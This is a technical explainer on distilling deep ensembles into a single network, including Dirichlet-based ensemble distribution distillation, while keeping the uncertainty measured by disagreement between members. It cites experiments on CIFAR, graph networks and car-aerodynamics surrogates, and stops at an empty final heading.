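# Distilling ensembles into a single network while keeping their epistemic uncertainty

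## What an ensemble's disagreement measures, and what averaging removes

A neural network classifier outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. These probabilities are usually informative for inputs that resemble the training data, but they can be badly wrong for other inputs. A network trained on handwritten digits has no output that means "not a digit", and it may put nearly all of its probability on some digit when the image shows a letter. A common remedy is to train several networks on the same task and compare their outputs. Whether they agree usually indicates whether the training data determines how to classify the input.

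Such a group of networks is called an ensemble, and each network in it is a member. Every prediction requires running every member, which takes a lot of compute, so engineers often train one more network to imitate the ensemble and then discard the ensemble. This process is called distillation, with the ensemble as the teacher and the new network as the student. Usually the student learns only the average of the members' outputs, which doesn't show whether the members agreed. Since 2019, researchers have looked for ways to train a student that keeps this information, including for inputs far from the training data, where it matters most.

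### Why the members agree on some inputs and differ on others

The standard recipe for a deep ensemble comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). It trains M copies of one architecture on the full training set, each with different random starting weights and a different random ordering of the examples, and averages their class probabilities to make a prediction. The paper recommends M = 5 by default. Bagging, an older technique, trains each member on its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. In the paper's experiments, random starting weights and ordering were enough on their own, and adding bagging made results worse.

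Averaging improves accuracy too. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured error rates of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten.

Networks with the same architecture and training data can learn different functions when they start from different weights. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks reached similar accuracy, but their weight vectors were nearly orthogonal and they labeled many of the same images differently. Snapshots from a single training run made nearly the same predictions, even when the weights had moved far between them.

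When Fort and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on unfamiliar images, photographed digits from SVHN, the divergence between members' predictions was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 for snapshots of one run, and 0.034 for the least diverse of their methods for sampling weights around a single solution. An ensemble built from one training run to save compute therefore has much less disagreement to pass on to a student.

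The usual explanation is that training pushes every member to fit the same labels, so their outputs roughly agree near the training data. Far from the data, no labels constrain the members, and each one's output depends on its initial weights and the path it took during training. These outputs tend to differ, but nothing forces them to. In the experiments of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, an ensemble trained on handwritten digits and tested on letters agreed most strongly on the letter I, which looks like a 1, so its disagreement did not reveal that I, like every other letter, was outside the task.

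In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) want an ensemble's members to disagree more as inputs get further from the training data, but treat this as dependent on how the ensemble was built. Anyone who plans to distil an ensemble therefore has to check that its members behave this way.

An ensemble of M networks has M times the parameters of one network and needs M times the computation for every prediction, for as long as the system runs. Training also takes M times the computation, but it happens only once and the members can train in parallel. In *Bayesian Dark Knowledge*, Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues (2015) had enough memory to store only one set of weights, even though their network had just 500,000 parameters.

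### Splitting the uncertainty in two

To say how uncertain a prediction is, researchers usually compute its entropy. For class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ the entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k .$$

A prediction's entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so the maximum for two classes is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats.

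An ensemble offers two places to apply this formula. One can average the members' probabilities and take the entropy of the average, or take each member's entropy and average those. The first number is never smaller than the second, and the difference between them is the quantity of interest:

$$\underbrace{H\!\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right]}_{\text{total uncertainty}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{expected aleatoric uncertainty}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

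In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) used this decomposition for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of the single fixed set in an ordinary network. The members of an ensemble stand in for samples from that distribution.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or class overlap in the data, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about the input, which more data can remedy. Mutual information is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty in classification. It is how much uncertainty about the label would fall, on average, if one learned which ensemble member's weights were right.

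Mutual information also equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each member's prediction and the ensemble's mean, which makes its link with disagreement explicit. The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln(p_k/q_k)$, measures how far a distribution $q$ is from a distribution $p$, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Mutual information is therefore zero exactly when all members give the same output.

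A case with two members and two classes shows the arithmetic.

| Members' outputs | Average | Total entropy | Average of the members' entropies | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

The average is the same in all three rows. In the top row, both members give each class a probability of 0.5. That is the right output for an ambiguous image, such as a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9, and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. In the bottom row, each member is fairly confident, but they disagree. The entropy of (0.9, 0.1) is $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.325$, which leaves 0.368 nats of the total for mutual information. The maximum mutual information for two members is 0.693 nats, which occurs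 when one outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1).

Depeweg and colleagues also give a version with variances, which suits numeric outputs. Total variance is the variance of the members' means (epistemic) plus the average of their variances (aleatoric). If the two classes are coded as 0 and 1, the total variance is 0.25 in both the top and bottom rows of the table. It splits into 0 epistemic and 0.25 aleatoric in the top row, and 0.16 and 0.09 in the bottom row.

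The split is useful for choosing new training data. In one of their experiments, the training points clustered around three input values, with few in between, and the noise varied with the input. The epistemic part rose in the gaps, as it should, but total uncertainty did not reveal them because the noise masked the rise. Choosing new data points by the epistemic part gave better models than choosing by the total on two of three test problems. The results were about the same on the third, where the two quantities rose and fell together.

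A deep ensemble captures only part of the epistemic uncertainty. Its members share one training set, so their disagreement reflects the randomness of training but misses the uncertainty from which examples happened to be collected. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, separated the two by training ensembles on many randomly reweighted copies of the data. Across two image benchmarks, a skin-lesion dataset, and a news dataset, the part due to data was 0.21 to 0.55 times the part due to training randomness. The ordinary deep ensemble closely tracked the training part, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.96. On these tasks, a deep ensemble therefore captures the larger share of the uncertainty and misses a smaller but not negligible one. Jain and Bates acknowledge that mutual information has known drawbacks as a measure, and that the two kinds of uncertainty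 often do not separate cleanly.

### Mean distillation

To distil an ensemble, engineers choose a transfer set, the inputs on which they will query the teacher and train the student. For each input $x$ they compute the members' average prediction $\bar p(x)$ and adjust the student's weights $\phi$ so that its own output $q_\phi(x)$ comes close to that average. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p(x)\,\big\|\,q_\phi(x)\big)\Big], \qquad \bar p(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(x).$$

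Mean distillation trains the student on the ensemble's average prediction, which is (0.5, 0.5) for all three rows of the table above. A bigger student or longer training cannot recover the difference between the rows, because averaging removes it before training starts. The student can at most reproduce the total uncertainty of 0.693 nats, and cannot divide it into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

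Showing the student one member at a time does not help either. Cross-entropy, the part of the KL divergence that depends on the student, is linear in the target:

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k} p_{m,k}\ln q_k \;=\; -\sum_k \bar p_k \ln q_k .$$

The loss depends on the members' predictions only through their average. To keep the spread of those predictions, the student needs a different kind of output or a different loss.

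None of this was a defect for the original purpose of mean distillation. Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil introduced the idea in 2006 as "model compression". They trained a small model on the outputs of a large ensemble to get the ensemble's accuracy from the small model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, credited that work and gave the technique its present name and form. They divide the network's raw class scores, the logits, by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, so that small differences among the unlikely classes affect the loss. Those differences carry information about how the teacher generalises. For example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it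 for a carrot.

Distillation was originally meant to preserve an ensemble's accuracy in a single network, and it largely did so in the speech-recognition experiment in "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network". A single network classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, an ensemble of ten reached 61.1%, and one student trained on the ensemble's averaged predictions reached 60.8%. The student kept more than 80% of the ensemble's gain and took a tenth of the computation to run.

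The recipe is still in use. *Barnamala* (2026), a paper on recognising handwritten Devanagari characters, distils the averaged output of nine networks at a temperature of 4, with a weight of 0.7 on the teacher's probabilities and 0.3 on the true labels.

Korattikara and colleagues wanted reliable probabilities, especially away from the training data, an aim closer to the concern here. They used the mean-distillation loss above, with a teacher made up of many weight settings sampled from an approximate Bayesian posterior. On a toy problem with two input dimensions and ten training points per class, an ordinary network gave near-certain answers even in corners of the plane that had no training data. They trained the students on points drawn at random from the whole region, including those corners.

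The ordinary network's KL divergence from a very accurate reference was 0.246, against 0.031 for a student of the same size and 0.009 for a student with an extra hidden layer. So mean distillation can teach a student the total uncertainty in regions without training data when the transfer set covers them, at least in two dimensions. No transfer set can cover the whole input space for images, and the digit-recognition experiment used training images with a very small amount of added noise. That student's error rate of 1.31% was close to the teacher's 1.27%, against 1.54% for an ordinary network, but these rates were measured only on familiar digits. Vadera and Marlin (2019), in *Assessing the Robustness of Bayesian Dark Knowledge to Posterior Uncertainty*, later found that a student with the teacher's architecture may not match the teacher well when the teacher's uncertainty is higher.

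In 2019, Malinin and colleagues proposed a new goal, which was for the student to reproduce the whole distribution of the members' predictions, including their spread as well as their average. They named this task ensemble distribution distillation. By their standard, every uncertainty measure computed from the student, including mutual information, should equal the one computed from the ensemble. Their own student outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class-probability vectors. Another approach gives the student a separate small output network for each member. *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to regression and to other families of distributions. Its training needs no labels, since the members' outputs are the targets.

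### Measuring success on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Three measures recur in experiments on distilled models.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\ln p$ over a test set, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct class. Lower is better. Confident mistakes raise it sharply, because a probability of 0.01 on the correct class adds 4.6 to the sum, while a probability of 0.9 adds 0.105. NLL is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by outputting the true probabilities.

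Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If a model gives 1,000 images a confidence of about 0.9 and gets 800 of them right, that bin has a gap of about 0.1.

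AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well an uncertainty score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Only the ordering of the scores matters, so doubling every score doesn't change the AUROC.

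NLL and ECE both require correct labels, and researchers normally compute them on test data from the same source as the training data. A good value therefore doesn't show how a network behaves on inputs unlike the test set. For example, two students could give identical outputs on all familiar inputs, while on all other inputs one outputs near-certainty and the other outputs equal probabilities. They would have the same NLL and ECE, but only the second would be safe to rely on when an input is unfamiliar.

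ECE is also a weak check on individual predictions, because it averages over a dataset. With ten equally common classes, a model that outputs 10% for every class on every image has an ECE of zero but is useless for telling the classes apart. ECE can be measured on corrupted images, because a blurred photograph of a dog still has a correct label. Lindqvist and colleagues measured it on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as added noise, at five strengths. But a photograph of something outside all the classes has no correct label, so there is no accuracy to compare with the model's confidence. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested calibration and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs separately for much the same reason.

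Mean distillation can improve calibration while making a network worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Malinin and colleagues distilled an ensemble of 100 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The mean-distilled student had a lower ECE than an ordinary single network (8.2% against 9.3%) and a better NLL (1.06 against 1.16). But it was slightly worse at telling CIFAR-100 images from LSUN, a set of unrelated scene photographs, with an AUROC of 73.8% against 75.6%. ECE and AUROC moved together on CIFAR-10, where the student was a little worse on both, and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where it was a little better on both. Malinin and colleagues also note that two other groups, with quite different set-ups, had reported better results for mean distillation on unfamiliar inputs.

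The CIFAR-100 figures also show roughly how much signal was lost to averaging and how much to poor copying by the student. On the LSUN comparison, the full ensemble scored 88.4% with mutual information as the uncertainty score and 82.4% with total entropy. Averaging removes those six points, so no mean-distilled student could have kept them. The further drop to 73.8% has another cause, since a mean-distilled student can in principle copy total entropy. This student had learned to copy it only on CIFAR-100 training images, and it copied it poorly on LSUN images. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble scored about 94% with either measure, so averaging lost almost nothing, but the student still scored only 89.0%.

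## Checking that the ensemble is worth distilling

A student can at best reproduce the disagreement among the ensemble's members, and in some ensembles the members give nearly the same output on almost every input. Checking for this before distillation takes much less compute than discovering it afterward, because the check only requires running networks that already exist.

### Measuring disagreement on three kinds of input

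The check needs a sample of the training data, held-out data from the same source, and one or more sets of inputs chosen to be unfamiliar. Every ensemble member is run on every input, and the members' outputs are kept separate. Their disagreement on each input is measured by mutual information or, for numeric outputs, by the variance of the members' means. In a good teacher, disagreement is lowest on the training data, somewhat higher on the held-out data, and clearly higher on the unfamiliar inputs.

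AUROC measures how well disagreement separates held-out inputs from unfamiliar ones. Using training inputs in place of held-out ones would inflate the score, because the ensemble disagrees unusually little on inputs it was trained on. A second AUROC, computed from the entropy of the average prediction, is a useful baseline because a mean-distilled student can also provide that entropy. If mutual information scores no better than this baseline, there is little reason to use a more complicated student for detection.

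Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, ran a check of this kind on five networks that predict air pressure and friction over a car's surface. They trained the networks only on fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail, and tested them on 100 new fastbacks and 100 cars of each of two unfamiliar body styles. The table compares the unfamiliar styles with the new fastbacks.

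| Body style | AUROC | Pressure error, relative to fastbacks | Disagreement on pressure, relative to fastbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notchback | 56.2% | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Estate | 88.3% | 1.35 | 1.11 |

The ensemble detected estates well but could hardly distinguish notchbacks from fastbacks. This mattered little here, since the error on notchbacks rose by only 4%. On estates the error rose by 35% and the disagreement by only 11%, so the disagreement rose with the error but understated the increase. Multiplying all the disagreement values by a constant can't fix this, because it leaves their ratios unchanged.

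A teacher can pass a test on one kind of unfamiliar input and fail on another, so the test sets should resemble the inputs the system may receive in use. *The Professor* (2026), a study of distilling two image-and-text models into one, found that the same pair of teachers was redundant on photographs of common objects but complementary on satellite images.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, lists several alternatives to mutual information, including the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different members. For an ensemble of five, the score ranges from 1 if the members are identical to 5 if they have nothing in common. The survey also lists comparisons of the networks' internal representations, but a student learns from outputs, so differences that don't affect the outputs don't help it.

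### Why members agree on their training data

An overparameterised network, one with more than enough parameters to fit its training set, can learn to assign a probability close to 1 to the correct label of nearly every training example. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (Nam, Yoon et al., 2021) shows that eight such networks trained on CIFAR-10 give almost identical outputs on randomly chosen training images.

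The disagreement between ensemble members, measured by mutual information, can't exceed the entropy of their average prediction. If the members of a two-class ensemble give the correct class an average probability of 0.999, that entropy is 0.008 nats, so their disagreement is at most 0.008 nats. The members often make different mistakes on held-out inputs, which they were not trained to fit.

Low disagreement on the training data is therefore normal and doesn't show that the teacher is bad, but a student distilled only on that data sees almost no examples of disagreement. Nam and colleagues address this by slightly altering the training images so that the members' outputs diverge. But if disagreement is also low on held-out and unfamiliar inputs, changing the transfer set will not help much. The worst case is a set of overconfident members that all favour the same wrong class. Their mutual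 information and total entropy are then both near zero, which leaves almost no epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty for the student to learn.

Larger networks may make this more likely. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose two groups each contain one network that outputs (0.9, 0.1) and one that outputs (0.1, 0.9). Both groups average to (0.5, 0.5), so the groups agree perfectly even though the networks inside them disagree by 0.368 nats. Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and found that as the groups grew, disagreement between them on SVHN digits collapsed and detection of those digits slowly got worse.

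Kirsch suggests that a wide network averages over many internal parts in a similar way. In an experiment on handwritten digits, wider networks were about as accurate but disagreed less. Their AUROC for telling digits from images of clothing still rose slightly, since the smaller scores ranked the images well. This is less reassuring for distillation than for using the ensemble directly, because a student has to reproduce much smaller differences, and its copying errors can be larger than those differences.

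### An ensemble with almost nothing to copy

Graph neural networks make predictions about sets of linked items, such as road networks and molecules. In the common message-passing design, each layer updates an item's representation using those of its neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested ordinary deep ensembles of these networks on eight classification and regression datasets. They used five members, repeated each experiment ten times, and found nearly the same trends with ten members.

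The ensemble members barely disagreed on any dataset. In regression, the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric variance was well below 1, whereas an earlier computer-vision study reported a ratio of about 5. In classification, mutual information rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum. Ensembles in computer vision typically assign about 20% higher likelihood to the correct answers than a single network does, but the gain here was below 1% in classification and usually about 5% in regression.

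To test performance under distribution shift, Vieira and colleagues trained on items whose neighbours have few links to one another and tested on items in tightly linked neighbourhoods. Predictions got much worse, with the share of variance explained falling from 0.60 to 0.36 on one regression dataset. Yet the ensemble's likelihood gain over a single network stayed below 3% on that dataset and below 1% on a classification dataset. They don't report how much the members disagreed on the shifted data, so the evidence that the members still agreed is indirect, though a large, useful disagreement would probably have produced a larger gain.

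The clearest failure was on a benchmark of traffic speeds in a road network. The ensemble's uncertainty was low everywhere and sometimes peaked at the training points, where it should have been lowest. Its NLL was 2.39, worse than the 1.37 of a baseline that predicts the same normal distribution for every input. A Bayesian version of the same kind of network scored 1.32, so the design can express more useful uncertainty than the ensemble did.

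The members had different weights. When Vieira and colleagues averaged those weights into one network, it generally performed worse than a single member, as one would expect if the weights were far apart. But very different weights can implement nearly the same function, so comparing weights can't replace comparing outputs.

Their explanation is that message passing makes predictions smooth across links. All members fit the labels at the training points, so their predictions agree there. If predictions also change little from one item to the next, the members have little room to move apart in between. For networks that fit the labels exactly, the argument gives a bound on the total epistemic variance:

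$$V_{\text{epi}} \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda_U}.$$

Here the energy of a set of predictions is the sum of squared differences between the predictions for linked items. The members' average energy is at most $\rho$, and $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the lowest energy that predictions matching the labels can have. $\lambda_U$ measures how well the links connect the unlabelled items to the labelled ones.

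For example, suppose three items are in a row, the two ends have labels 0 and 1, and a member predicts $z$ for the middle one. The energy is $z^2 + (1-z)^2$, which has its minimum of 0.5 at $z = 0.5$, and $\lambda_U$ is 2. If the members' average energy is at most 0.6, the variance of $z$ across members is at most $(0.6 - 0.5)/2 = 0.05$, whatever random seeds are used.

The bound applies to predictions about individual items and doesn't cover how training proceeds, so it can't explain why the Bayesian network did better on the traffic data. It does fit the ensemble's largest gain among the regression datasets, which came on one where linked items often have different values, so a good model has to be less smooth.

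### What the spread of an ensemble estimates

Even when members disagree, the amount of disagreement may not equal the epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026) argues in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the disagreement instead reflects the training procedure, and proves this in two settings.

In the first, a hidden coin toss determines whether the label at some input is 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the available data contains no information about the toss. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats. An ideal ensemble would show it, with half its members outputting 0.9 and half 0.1. But developers train networks that must handle new small datasets without retraining on many such problems, each with its own toss. The output with the lowest expected loss is then 0.5, and every well-trained member converges to it. In Young's experiment with eight members, mutual information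 fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.368.

The second setting is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble. It is a linear model, $f(x) = x^\top w$, with more weights than training examples and no noise in the labels. Each member starts from random weights with standard deviation $\alpha$, and gradient descent fits the data exactly. Training changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs span, and in all other directions the initial weights survive untouched. A Bayesian who assumes in advance that the true weights have standard deviation $\tau$ is also left with that original uncertainty in those directions. At a new input $x_\star$, the two variances are

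$$\text{ensemble: } \alpha^2 \lVert P_N x_\star \rVert^2, \qquad \text{Bayesian posterior: } \tau^2 \lVert P_N x_\star \rVert^2,$$

where $P_N x_\star$ is the part of $x_\star$ at right angles to all the training inputs. The ensemble therefore misstates the posterior variance by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$, its variance is a hundred times too small. Young trained ensembles of 256 members with 60 weights and 20 examples, and their variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

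But the factor is the same for every input, so disagreement in this model still ranks inputs correctly despite having the wrong size, and the AUROC is unaffected. The first setting is worse because the disagreement disappears. Young places practical ensembles somewhere between these two settings.

Jain and Bates defend deep ensembles with a theorem about the bootstrap, the method they used in their experiments, which retrains models on randomly reweighted data. They prove that the ratio of the retrained models' disagreement to the Bayesian mutual information approaches 1 as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that some setting of the model's weights gives the true probabilities and that enough data would identify it. They acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks and that the result may not hold for small datasets.

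The theorem is consistent with Young's linear result, since many settings of the weights fit the data equally well in that model. It doesn't directly cover deep ensembles. If training always found a single best setting, an ensemble trained on one dataset with different seeds would show no disagreement. The case for deep ensembles rests on experiments by Jain and Bates. Their figures together imply that a deep ensemble recovered roughly 54% to 78% of the bootstrap estimate. They measured this on test data from the same sources as the training data, so it is only weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

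Treating an ensemble's disagreement as a score to be tested is therefore safer than treating it as a measurement, in nats, of the model's epistemic uncertainty. A student that copies the score perfectly also copies its arbitrary scale, so any alarm threshold has to be set from data.

### Making the members differ

Adding members makes the estimate of disagreement less noisy. Tangsali and colleagues give the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from $M$ members as about $1/\sqrt{2(M-1)}$, assuming independent, normally distributed outputs. That is 35% for five members, 24% for ten and 16% for twenty. Distillation makes a large teacher more practical than usual, because a Dirichlet student takes the same compute to run however many members it learned from. Extra members add only to the compute needed to train and query the teacher.

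Adding members doesn't help much if they all resemble each other. The oldest way to make them differ is to train each on a resampled version of the data (bagging). *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) warns that bagging can make an ensemble perform worse than a single network trained on all the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues likewise reported poor results with bagging.

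Small datasets are different. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) used a simulation based on protein data to compare networks trained on fixed target values with networks trained on freshly simulated ones. With fewer than 5,000 examples, the randomness of the targets contributed more variance than the randomness of training. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) compared four ways to train an ensemble that forecasts Alzheimer's disease and found that resampling gave the most varied internal representations. Jain and Bates compromise by giving every example a random positive weight, so each member still trains on all the data.

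Another option is to change what each member optimises. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) train each member on a different share of the hardest examples in every batch, from the hardest half to the whole batch, to make the members represent different guesses about how future data will differ from the training data. With 20 members trained on CIFAR-10 and mutual information as the score, the AUROC against CIFAR-100 images was 91.6%, compared with 90.6% for an ordinary ensemble. The accuracy of the average prediction also rose, from 95.7% to 96.4%. Accuracy matters here because members can also disagree more when they have simply become worse.

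Randomised prior functions, which Ian Osband, John Aslanides and Albin Cassirer proposed in 2018, address Young's complaint about scale more directly. Each member's output is the sum of a trainable network and a second network with fixed random weights. Training makes the sum fit the data, but away from the data the fixed networks make the members' predictions differ. In the linear model, if the trainable weights start at zero and the fixed ones have standard deviation $\tau$, the ensemble's variance equals the posterior variance. Someone still has to choose $\tau$, but it is then an explicit assumption about the task rather than a side effect of initialisation.

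## Distilling into a Dirichlet distribution

A student can keep the ensemble's disagreement by outputting a Dirichlet distribution over class-probability vectors, so that each draw stands in for one member's prediction. The Dirichlet needs only one parameter per class, so the student is no larger than an ordinary classifier.

### How a Dirichlet distribution encodes disagreement

A Dirichlet distribution over $K$ classes has $K$ positive parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$, its concentration parameters. Its density at a probability vector $\pi$ is

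$$\mathrm{Dir}(\pi;\alpha)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_c \Gamma(\alpha_c)}\prod_{c=1}^{K}\pi_c^{\alpha_c-1},\qquad \alpha_0=\sum_{c=1}^{K}\alpha_c ,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial. The average probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, so the ratios between the parameters determine the average prediction. The total concentration $\alpha_0$ determines how tightly the draws cluster around that average.

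Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction, as it is for an ensemble. The expected aleatoric part also has an exact formula,

$$\sum_{c}\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\big[\psi(\alpha_0+1)-\psi(\alpha_c+1)\big],$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$. Mutual information is the difference between the two, and computing it takes a single run of the network. With two classes and parameters (1, 1), for example, the aleatoric part is $\psi(3)-\psi(2)=0.5$, which leaves $0.693-0.5=0.193$ nats.

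| Parameters | Average | Total entropy | Expected aleatoric part | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.386 | 0.307 |
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| (5, 5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.646 | 0.048 |
| (50, 50) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |

With parameters (50, 50), about 95% of draws give the first class a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, like an ensemble whose members all give the two classes similar probabilities. With (1, 1), every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Parameters below 1 push the draws towards 0 or 1, like members that are confident in different classes. When all the parameters are large, mutual information is close to $(K-1)/(2\alpha_0)$ whatever the average class probabilities are, so doubling the total concentration $\alpha_0$ roughly halves it.

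### The 2019 method

Malinin and colleagues begin by running every member on every training image and storing the outputs separately. The student's final layer produces one number $z_c$ per class, and its concentration parameters are $\alpha_c=e^{z_c}$. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the members' actual outputs as likely as possible under its Dirichlet distribution. For one image, the loss is

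$$-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln \mathrm{Dir}(\pi_m;\alpha) = -\ln\Gamma(\alpha_0)+\sum_c\ln\Gamma(\alpha_c)-\sum_c(\alpha_c-1)\,\frac1M\sum_{m}\ln\pi_{m,c}.$$

This loss uses the members' average log-probabilities, whereas mean distillation uses their average probabilities. Averaging log-probabilities makes the loss sensitive to disagreement between members. If two members both output (0.5, 0.5), the average log-probability of each class is −0.693. If they output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), it is −1.204, although the average probabilities are the same.

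The logarithms can also become infinite, because a computer may round a tiny probability to zero. Malinin and colleagues therefore mix each member's output with a uniform distribution, which they give a weight of 0.0001.

Getting the training to start well is a harder problem. The ensemble members are so confident on training images that their outputs usually lie in a corner of the space of probability vectors. An untrained student's Dirichlet has most of its mass near the centre, so the two distributions hardly overlap and the loss is difficult to minimise.

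The remedy is temperature annealing, which starts training at a high temperature and gradually lowers it. Malinin and colleagues divide the members' logits by a temperature $T$ and set the student's Dirichlet parameters to $e^{z_c/T}$, where $z_c$ is the student's logit for class $c$. In a two-class problem, a member whose logits differ by 10 gives its preferred class a probability of 0.99995 at $T=1$ but only 0.73 at $T=10$. A high temperature moves the members' outputs towards equal class probabilities, where the student can match them, but it also shrinks the differences between members. Lowering the temperature restores these differences. For CIFAR-10, the temperature stayed at 10 for 30 epochs (passes through the training data), fell steadily to 1 over the next 30, and stayed there for the last 30.

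Annealing the temperature was essential in the image experiments. The starting temperature had to be at least 5, and raising it above 10 helped little. A teacher with twenty members gave better results than one with five, but adding more than twenty brought no clear gain.

### Results on small images

The main experiments used an ensemble of 100 VGG-16 networks. Malinin and colleagues chose this architecture, already old in 2019, to keep the set-up simple. The table gives their results as percentages, with AUROC measured against LSUN scene photographs. AUROC is computed from mutual information for the teacher and the Dirichlet student, and from total entropy for the other two.

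| Dataset and measure | Single network | Teacher | Mean-distilled student | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, error | 8.0 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, AUROC | 91.3 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-100, error | 30.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ECE | 9.3 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC | 75.6 | 88.4 | 73.8 | 83.8 |
| TinyImageNet, error | 41.8 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.6 |
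| TinyImageNet, ECE | 18.3 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 7.2 |
| TinyImageNet, AUROC | 67.5 | 69.3 | 68.7 | 70.4 |

The Dirichlet student was better calibrated than a single network on all three datasets. Its ECE was slightly lower than the teacher's on CIFAR-10, but about four times as high on CIFAR-100 and about twice as high on TinyImageNet. NLL improved less. On CIFAR-100 it was 1.14 for the Dirichlet student, compared with 1.16 for a single network, 1.06 for the mean-distilled student and 0.88 for the teacher.

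The clearest gain in detecting unfamiliar images was on CIFAR-100, where the student recovered about two thirds of the teacher's advantage over a single network. Some of this gain didn't depend on separating the two kinds of uncertainty, since the student's total entropy alone reached an AUROC of 80.6%, compared with 73.8% for the mean-distilled student. Using mutual information added another 3.2 points. On the other two datasets, the teacher's advantage was only two or three points, so there was little for any student to recover. Adding auxiliary data to the transfer set raised the AUROC to 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and 86.5% on CIFAR-100 but made no difference on TinyImageNet.

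### Why the student is more uncertain than its teacher

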